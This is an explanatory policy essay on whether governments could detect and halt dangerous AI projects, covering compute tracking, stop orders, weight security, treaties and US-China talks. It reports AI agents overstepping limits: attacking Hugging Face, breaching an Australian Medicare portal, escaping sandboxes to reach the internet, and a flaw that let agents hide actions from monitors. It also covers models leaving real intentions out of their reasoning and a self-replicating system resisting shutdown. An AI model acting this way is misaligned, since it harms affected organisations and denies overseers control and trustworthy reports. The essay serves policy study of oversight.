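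Each chip uses about 1.2 kilowatts, as much as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 draws about 120 megawatts continuously for months. That takes large transmission lines, which almost always run above ground, and the buildings give off heat that satellites can detect. To hide a cluster, a state could put the chips inside a mountain and power them with diesel generators. If Anyone Builds It roughly estimates that 10,000 chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day. At that rate, a three-month run on 100,000 chips would need about 900 tankers, and somebody would notice them. The companion presents all this as a first draft by people who aren't experts in international law, but the tanker estimate doesn't depend on the law.

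Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Smugglers leave no sales records, and Barnett expects that some states would stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming. Inspectors could account for nearly all of the world's AI computing power, because most of it sits in relatively few large data centres, but they could still miss enough for one secret training run.

A satellite image also can't show what the chips are doing. Barnett describes devices that would distinguish training from ordinary use, but these are still prototypes, so a government that wanted an answer this year would have to send people inside.

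### Learning what happened inside

In 2026 even the companies were slow to find out what their own models had done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. There were earlier signs in OpenAI's own systems. According to its technical report on the incident, agents had used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways in May to communicate with one another, and in early July they had compromised it, which led to an outage.

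In Australia the delay was much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. It was reviewing earlier runs because of the Hugging Face attack, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).
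- On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon.
- The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The government's own systems never detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

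The hypothetical state allowed 30 days for detection. If it had to wait 83 days, as Australia did, it would finish late even with a signed order ready from the start:

83 + 60 + 0 + 5 = 148 days, against a limit of 120

The comparison is a little harsh. A law with a short reporting deadline would probably have made OpenAI send its email a month sooner. But no reporting rule could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. A government that relies on a company to report dangerous behaviour will usually learn of it after the company does. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

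### Switching it off

A government could usually send an order to stop a large training run to the developer, the cloud company that owns the chips, the operator of the building or the electricity supplier. Any of the last three could stop the computers without the developer's help. Officials could confirm the shutdown at the electricity meter, because a drop of 120 megawatts is hard to fake. The halt would destroy little work, but because the developer could resume from its last checkpoint when the power came back, somebody would have to make sure the computers stayed off.

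It is harder to work out who should receive a stop order when the activity is spread out. In July, Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its own systems, but it could not shut down the models behind them because it did not know whose they were. Perez warns that stopping an AI agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. Training can be spread out too, and researchers at frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing methods for training one model across many separate clusters, each possibly too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

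A stop order becomes much harder to enforce once training has finished, because the model can then run on a few chips. Eight of them draw about ten kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses, which is too little for a satellite to detect. Barnett concludes that if a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which is a far bigger job than monitoring only the large ones.

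A hidden copy on eight chips would still be much weaker than the original project. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips could run the equivalent of a million researchers. At the same ratio, eight chips would support 80. They could still do serious research, but they would have no large cluster on which to test their ideas. Shutting the big data centres would therefore greatly slow the project even if officials missed a copy, and the government would have to use the extra time to look for it.

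### Securing the weights and the staff

A team that expects an order can copy the weights before it arrives. In June the American government gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline before sending a formal order. A fast office connection, at ten gigabits per second, can move one terabyte in about 13 minutes. Officials could arrive unannounced, but the team may already have made copies.

Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model exists, a government should at least monitor how the developer uses its computers and watch for anyone removing the weights. Even a tamper-proof log of the training run would not rule out a secret copy, because someone with access to the chips might reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as power use. This would be far easier for the developer than for a thief, since the developer already has the machines.

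American regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. After the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops, the Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order that required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and banned it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Perez notes that regulators rely on the company's own sworn statement that it carried out the deletion, as they did with Everalbum, and that further training can make a model derived from a forbidden one hard to recognise. The ban on use is easier to enforce because customers and staff might see a new camera system, whereas nobody outside an AI laboratory would see it using a forbidden model to write code.

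Even after officials locked up the machines, the researchers would still know how to build another system. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that hundreds or a few thousand people are able to improve frontier algorithms, although conservative estimates could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. If the group is small, inspectors could interview each researcher regularly. Barnett doubts that this would work if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. He also thinks any pause lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, because new methods would otherwise let people do the forbidden work with fewer chips.

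Most researchers would probably obey a clear law, and a government could make that easier by paying them to work on other things. The United States did this with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, and the companion suggests something similar for AI. Paying 2,000 researchers an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $2 billion a year. By comparison, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the companion's price for a common AI chip in 2025. Neither the law nor the payments would help much once a model could do the research itself, because a restart would then need only the weights, some chips and one person willing to run them.

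### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make AI harder to restrain, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | people defeat the monitoring of chips | governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production | |
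| Training limits | | training spreads across small clusters; restrictions on research fail | algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training |
| Dangerous models | | | someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators are weak | society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states | |

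The five entries in the last column all involve knowledge or files that people can copy. A government can seize a smuggled chip, and voters can remove a minister who opposed inspections, but neither can make researchers everywhere forget a better algorithm. The new methods in the table include letting an existing model work longer on a problem, which can raise its ability without more training.

The list includes developing a dangerous model, even if nobody releases it, because other governments could not confirm that its owner had deleted every copy. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen developments on the list could lead directly to this one. Losing track of chips, for instance, could let someone train a dangerous model in secret.

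The worst case in the dangerous-models row is the last, a system that might find its own computers, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disrupting electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, or shutting down the internet. He adds that even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. These ratings are one researcher's judgement and come from an institute that wants governments to restrain AI, but it is hard to think of a way to take back a file once it has been published.

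Better algorithms would weaken a stop order even if nobody broke the rules. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the computing it needs falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, the range of estimates Barnett cites, the number of chips needed later for the same model, in the same time and with chips no faster than now, is:

chips needed = 100,000 ÷ (annual factor)^(years)

| Years from now | Chips at 3 times a year | Cost at $30,000 a chip | Chips at 60 times a year | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
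|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3 billion | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| 1 | 33,300 | $1 billion | 1,670 | $50 million |
| 2 | 11,100 | $330 million | 28 | $830,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | $110 million | fewer than one | under $30,000 |

At the slow rate, a run three years from now would still need a well-funded company and about 4.4 megawatts, which an electricity supplier would notice but might not find suspicious. At the fast rate, one person with one chip could complete it in about half the time the original run took.

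After three years the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 8,000, so these rates are too uncertain to use for setting a date. They also describe past progress, which researchers made with plenty of chips for their experiments. A ban that took those chips away might slow the decline, while AI systems that did the research might speed it up. But even at the slow rate, a limit that catches every dangerous project today would miss some within a few years unless governments kept lowering it.

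### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study is the broadest evidence on whether people stop AI systems that are doing harm. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a nonprofit has run since 2020. Perez began with 1,480, set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 because AI was only incidental to the harm.

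That figure sounds worse than it is, partly because Perez defines a stop narrowly. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a shutdown that quietly prevented an accident is less likely to appear in it.

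When somebody did stop a system, it was usually an institution. Companies withdrew the product in 76 cases, officials ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32. This gives some support to relying on legal orders instead of an off switch, though few of the orders concerned anything like a training run.

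Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases somebody could have acted but did not, and in 632 a stop was possible but nobody had put the necessary law or technology in place. He classified none as impossible to stop. For agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, but 15 of those 30 were vehicles and eight were robots. Only six were software agents, too few to support much of a conclusion about a laboratory running many of them.

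The two language models that did the first round of coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed in about 80 percent of cases on whether and how a system had been stopped. But Perez's statistics imply that they would have agreed in about 63 percent by chance alone, because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category. They agreed in only 60 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

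The main finding probably holds despite these problems. Perez resolved doubtful cases in favour of a stop, and resolving them the other way would have raised the figure from 80 percent to about 86 percent. His division between missing law and missing technology is much less reliable, because he used a blanket rule to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Neither finding measures the chance that a determined government would fail, since in most of these incidents no government tried.

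### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that a developer can halt its own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the whole industry to agree on safety standards but said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

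OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models resumed on 1 October. This pause is the more useful precedent because it covered internal use as well as training. Internal use would be the hardest part for an outside inspector to check, but the company could tell its own staff to stop.

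These halts were short, and OpenAI decided when to end each one. It also continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest planned run was on hold. The September pause lasted eleven days, less than a tenth of the recent doubling time for time horizons, so OpenAI lost little of its lead. A company might be far less willing to stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws before restarting. In August it had announced a system that would alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour and would need 20 percent more computing power. Thirty minutes would be fast enough for most purposes, but the system works by reading a model's written reasoning, and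 OpenAI's research in 2025 had found that models can learn to leave their real intentions out of that reasoning.

### Companies, small teams and states

An order against a known company would very probably end a training run within the hypothetical state's five days. Officials know the company's address, its cloud and electricity suppliers can cut off service without its cooperation, and most employees would not want to risk prison. Stopping the company from using a finished model in-house would require inspectors who could read its logs. Even a cooperative company might miss some of what its AI agents do. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in October that they had found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups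 had not verified this.

A small team can't train a frontier model today, so it would probably start from published weights. The government would have almost no chance of finding the team's few chips without an informer, and stopping one team wouldn't stop others with the same weights. The government would therefore have to issue the order earlier, to the company that was about to publish the weights. That will work only until small teams can train such a model themselves, which according to the table could take many years or fewer than three.

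A foreign state can ignore the order. Satellites might find its data centres, and Barnett thinks outside pressure might manage a few uncooperative states, unless they had too many untracked chips. Bombing a data centre would stop a training run, but it might start a war and would not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere. If the government's own military ran the project in secret, the officials responsible for enforcing the order might not be cleared to know it existed.

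## The case for preparing the power in advance, at home and between states

People who want governments to prepare accept much of the case against improvised action. They agree that a legislature that starts drafting after the alarm will probably finish too late, and that a hurried order may leave the laboratory running. But they argue that a state could pass the law, gather the evidence and test the off switches years before it needs them. This preparation would shorten the four steps of the response time in the timing condition. A few of the proposals would also lengthen T, the time available, by making a dangerous AI slower or harder to build.

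### What a state could set up now

Barnett recommends steps that he thinks would impose little burden today and keep restraint possible later. Governments would find out where existing AI chips are and require that new ones run only if their location is verified. Small buyers would face limits on buying chips directly but could rent computing time from large data centres. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and the law would protect employees who warned officials.

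Tracking chips would help officials detect projects sooner, mainly those run by smugglers and newcomers, since officials already know where the big companies are. The reports and warnings would help officials understand the projects sooner. Barnett also wants export controls to keep chip-making equipment in few countries. These would leave fewer places where a rival could build the same system, which would lengthen T without making officials any faster.

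Winter and Bullock want many of the same things, although they oppose a ban on frontier AI. They think governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing to regulate. They support a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call in during an emergency, Senator Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill, and rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

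They also want an agency, rather than the statute, to define which models the rules cover. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the $100 million threshold, while an agency could have changed it quickly.

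Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them. Their programme would therefore speed up detection and understanding, but it would give governments authority to act sooner only where a legislature had already passed one of those conditional rules.

Perez would add the authority. The first of his two proposed layers is meant to make a stop possible. Companies that control any part of a running system would have to maintain a way to halt it and agree before deployment on who does what. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. In an emergency, an agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect an AI agent to its tools to interrupt a specified activity. None of the forty instruments he surveyed gives anyone that emergency power.

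He would make cooperation compulsory partly because of the Conficker worm, which began infecting computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it, but one participant said afterwards that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez's second layer is for cases where a stop comes too late, halts only part of the system or meets resistance from the AI. It consists of backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage, such as a hospital's ability to keep working without its AI. These measures reduce the harm from a late response without making the response faster, and they do so only if the system has not yet passed the point of no return.

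A narrower version of the first layer is before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a pattern of use and shut the system down. After an incident that meets the bill's definition, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, and they would have to preserve the weights and records.

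This would shorten the time needed for authority and execution, but only after something had gone wrong. The secretary might have no incident to cite if a project was improving itself quietly. Perez also points out that the bill does not cover the power supply or the computing hardware, and does not specify the order in which a company should take the four measures. The bill will lapse in January if it has not passed by then.

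Outside evaluators who work permanently inside the laboratories would do the most to improve understanding. Dario Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in September, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it the same day. Barnett's model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. An evaluator who already knew the company's systems would not need the 11 weeks that METR spent at Anthropic. But if the scheme is voluntary, the company can end it, and an evaluator who finds something alarming can only report it.

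| Proposal | Steps it shortens | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's chip tracking and reporting | detection, understanding | authority |
| Winter and Bullock's programme | detection, understanding | authority, unless a conditional rule already exists |
| Perez's first layer | understanding, authority, execution | detection of hidden projects |
| AI Kill Switch Act | authority, execution | everything before the first incident |
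| Resident evaluators | understanding | authority |

Suppose that reporting cuts the hypothetical state's detection time from 30 days to 10, resident evaluators cut understanding from 60 to 20, and tested switches cut execution from 5 to 2. If getting authority still takes 90 days, the total is 122 days, two days too late. A standing power that takes three days to use would cut the total to 35 days. Without the other improvements, that power would still bring the total to 98 days (30 + 60 + 3 + 5), which is also in time. Winter and Bullock leave out this power, the most useful item for this state, though they have a serious reason. None of these combinations would be fast enough for a hard takeoff that left ten days.

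Some engineers would go further and build the stop into the chips, which would run only while a regulator or manufacturer kept renewing their permission. Officials could then halt a project by withholding renewal. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, also favours kill switches in chips, but acknowledges that they would not be enough on their own because there may be no warning. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, argued in 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Perez's answer is to require proof of who sent each stop command and of their authority to send it, through a mechanism that the AI could not reach. Nobody has yet shown that such a mechanism would withstand a hostile government.

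### An agency that acts before Congress

American drug law already lets an agency act first and the legislature decide later. Under the ordinary procedure, the government needs a scientific evaluation and public comment before it can ban a new drug, which typically took six to twelve months in the early 1980s. Chemists exploited the delay by slightly altering a banned molecule and selling the new version, which was not yet on the list of banned drugs.

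In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a drug temporarily when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must first publish a notice, wait at least 30 days, and consider how people are abusing the drug and what risk it poses to public health. The ban can now last two years, or three if the ordinary procedure is under way. Making or selling the drug is a crime from the day the order takes effect.

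The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* in 1991. The defendants, who had made a stimulant, argued that Congress had unlawfully given the Attorney General its power to define crimes. The Court held that the required findings limited the Attorney General's discretion enough to make the delegation lawful. It added that defendants could challenge a temporary order when prosecuted under it, even though the statute bars direct review of the order. A carefully written emergency power over AI would probably survive the same challenge, although the present Court is more suspicious of broad delegation.

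The power has been most useful against fentanyl. Manufacturers kept producing new variants as officials banned old ones, so on 29 December 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice that it would ban the whole chemical family. The order took effect 39 days later. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the agency acted.

The agency has also made mistakes. It used the power against MDMA, or ecstasy, in 1985, but two federal appeals courts later threw out prosecutions because the Attorney General had never formally delegated the power to the agency. In 2016 it announced a plan to temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many people took for pain. It withdrew the plan within seven weeks, after protests from users and members of Congress. The notice period caused some delay, but it worked as a check on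 the agency.

An AI law that copied the 30-day wait would be too slow for the hypothetical state:

30 + 60 + 30 + 5 = 125 days, against a limit of 120

If officials published the notice halfway through their 60 days of study, the wait would add no time and they would finish on day 95. But the notice would warn the developer, who could copy the weights in minutes. Congress could instead let the order take effect at once and require a hearing within days.

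The drug law's finding of danger would be harder to copy in an AI law. Drug officials can usually point to overdoses, and a chemist can test a seized powder to see whether it belongs to the banned family. Officials facing a self-improving AI may have no victims to point to and no agreed test for whether a model can improve its successor. A court would probably accept a lower standard of proof for a three-week pause than for a permanent ban, so orders under the AI law would need to be shorter than those under the drug law.

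### If the project moves abroad

A domestic power to stop the project may only drive it abroad. Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first, and the law professor John McGinnis later made the same argument in more legal detail.

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, thought that a country that gave up AI research would increase the incentive for rogue states to pursue it. He thought a treaty would not help, because inspectors had failed to stop nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran, and AI would be harder to inspect. A nuclear bomb needs substantial infrastructure and there are relatively few technical ways to build one, but he believed that people could do AI research "in a garage". He doubted that a country could even enforce a ban on its own residents, since the work was easy and the rewards were large. He preferred that the government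 fund friendly AI research through panels of scientists, as it funds medical research.

McGinnis's argument about the garage was reasonable in 2010 but does not describe frontier training today, which uses more electricity than a small town. It could become true again if the amount of computing needed keeps falling. His argument about rewards has become stronger, since AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. He also thought that fears of an uncontrollable AI were overblown, partly because a machine would not have the drives that evolution gave to animals. A government that disagreed would have less reason to want to win the race.

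Leahy and Alfour raise the same objection in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, even though they write on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They oppose a ban on new American data centres because companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. They quote a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once suggested playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. They also mention founders who have set up AI companies in Israel and France, and researchers who have returned to China.

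These anecdotes show that people and ideas move easily, but none of them involves a company fleeing a ban. Bitcoin mining is a better test because China banned it in 2021 and because, like AI, it depends on buildings full of specialised chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of global mining fell from 46 percent in April to nothing in July, while the American share doubled to about 35 percent by the end of August. In September China's share was back to about 22 percent, because many miners had gone underground or had been hiding their location all along. McGinnis's two predictions had both come true within five months of the crackdown.

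AI companies would find it harder to relocate than the miners did. A frontier cluster needs its chips close together and tightly connected, whereas mining machines can work in any shed with cheap power. More importantly, the miners had other countries to move to. A developer that left the United States would need chips in its new country, and the US government can refuse an export licence or require the host government to apply the same stop. This leverage depends on the concentrated supply of chips and chip-making machines, which is why Barnett wants to preserve that concentration. It works less well against China, which makes its own, less advanced AI chips. It also would not prevent a team from carrying a finished model to a country that already had a few suitable chips.

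Leahy and Alfour propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. Members would inspect one another and punish outsiders with export controls, sanctions or, in the extreme case, force. But this condition also gives countries that stay out the power to keep the agreement from taking effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force thirty years later because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

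### A worldwide limit on training

In the most developed plan for such an agreement, which Barnett takes from work by Scher and colleagues in 2025, states would prohibit training runs above a set compute limit. To enforce the limit, they would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to ensure that they went only to those centres. Devices on or around the chips would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. States would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let one another verify compliance with all these measures. People could keep using existing AI systems.

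The parts of the plan depend on one another. Suppose a treaty forbade training runs above 10^24 operations and let anyone keep up to 16 chips unregistered. At the chip speed used in the first section, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days, so the limit would have little effect unless inspectors could find a cluster of that size. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, after two years the 16 chips could train a model as capable as the five-year one in under seven months. This is why the plan restricts some research, even though that is otherwise its least attractive part.

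Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system, a "Compute Pause Button", in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It adds limits built into chips, identity checks on people who buy computing power, and quotas on chip production. Experts would lower the training limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance using less computing power. The researchers accept that not all the hardware controls are ready. Speed is also a difficulty. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second, one size mentioned in regulatory proposals, would complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have to approve such a run beforehand, because they would have little time to react once it started.

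If the monitoring devices proved unreliable, Barnett suggests, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off. This would be much easier to verify but would also end the ordinary use of AI on those chips. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for letting a rival in, since under them the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites. The two governments distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, yet under an earlier missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah.

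Unlike missiles, though, model weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the Soviet biological weapons programme may be a closer comparison. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and after joining it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in 1979, but learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected ten years later. The Soviet case suggests that even if other countries noticed a government secretly recruiting AI researchers, as Barnett thinks they might, they could be unable to prove anything.

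Military data centres and classified research would remain the hardest to inspect. A state could also stockpile chips before the treaty takes effect, and the only good response the treaty's supporters have is to start counting chips soon.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments have agreed to much less. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

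The United States and China have not quite agreed on what to call the subject either. Trump calls it "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control.

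On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month, to advance the dialogue (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

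The channel could help one government learn sooner about a dangerous system in the other country, but only if the other government knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's intrusion in Australia, and a hotline between presidents would not have shortened that delay. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

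Neither country has offered to limit training or admit inspectors. The talks could still help later, because two governments that had already compared tests would spend less time arguing about whether an alarm was genuine. Barnett suggests they next exchange the locations of their main AI data centres and information about what their models can do. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

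### Abuse, mistakes and lost benefits

A president with the power to halt an AI company could also use it to threaten a company that has annoyed him. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example, and Winter and Bullock cite it to explain why they would not widen emergency powers. They note that cutting a company out of the defence supply chain might be the right response to a real emergency, which makes it hard to write a law that allows only the good uses. They rely on oversight by elected politicians to limit abuse more generally, and would let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

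Perez tries to limit the power. Officials would have to give reasons for each order, name the activity to stop, and specify the conditions for resuming it and who would decide whether the company had met them. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and the company could get a prompt review. This would be a clear improvement on what happened in June, when Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days under a letter that the government did not publish. But unless Congress also closed off the older routes, an angry official could still use a vague export rule instead of the new statute with its strict conditions. Even if Congress did so, a determined president might ignore the restriction, and prompt review helps only if the government obeys the judge.

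Honest officials would also make mistakes, probably many. Suppose that one project in 100 is dangerous, and that evaluators recognise 95 percent of the dangerous projects but wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 projects, they would catch nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five stops in six would be mistaken. A government might reasonably accept that error rate if each stop lasted three weeks and a missed project could end in catastrophe. It would be harder to defend if stops lasted a year, or if companies learned to hide alarming results to avoid being stopped.

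Stopping can also do direct harm. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez found only one other proposal that weighed the downsides of stopping. The risk is smaller for a training run or in-house research, because no hospital or bank depends on an unreleased model. The stops that matter most for self-improvement would therefore be among the least harmful if ordered by mistake, though the company would still lose time and money. Compensating companies for mistaken stops would make the power fairer and might make companies more candid.

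Surveillance is harder to limit. *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that few people keep dozens of top AI chips at home, so most would not notice a ban on AI research and development. That is true now, but the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling, and a regime that tried to keep up would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. Restricting research slows that decline, so more intrusion on scientists means less on everybody else. But interviewing researchers about their work would be intrusive from the start, and in the United States it might conflict with the First Amendment. Supporters of a treaty have not said how much intrusion they would consider too much.

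The objection about lost benefits depends on how long a stop lasts. McGinnis hoped that AI would warn governments about other dangers, and Winter and Bullock argue that it might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. *Can a technology really be stopped?* replies that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and would exempt medical AI that is narrow and adequately overseen. This reply persuades only readers who already believe that superintelligence would be fatal. For others, the better answer is that preparing the power to stop a project sacrifices few of AI's benefits until someone uses that power. A ten-year ban on more capable models might delay several cures, but registering chips or testing an off switch does not.

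### When the government is the builder

All these proposals assume that the state wants to stop the project, but it might prefer to own it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government brought the most advanced AI work under its own control. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips that private companies could no longer do frontier training. The power that others hope to use for a pause would then remove private competition to a government project.

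She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes ways to keep such a project stoppable. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to make a case that continuing was safe. It would need permission to train a new model or give it more access, and Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse. The project would also work on ways to verify a treaty, in case its leaders decided to negotiate instead of race.

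For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies adopted in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government laboratory with a similar system could respond very quickly, since a single organisation would detect the danger, have the authority to act and carry out the response.

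Even a fast message helps only if someone is willing to act on it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and it never reached him. A board with a legal veto would be harder to ignore, but a government that thought it was a few months ahead of China would be under great pressure to appoint members who would not use the veto. If the project were secret, the courts and most of Congress might not know about it.
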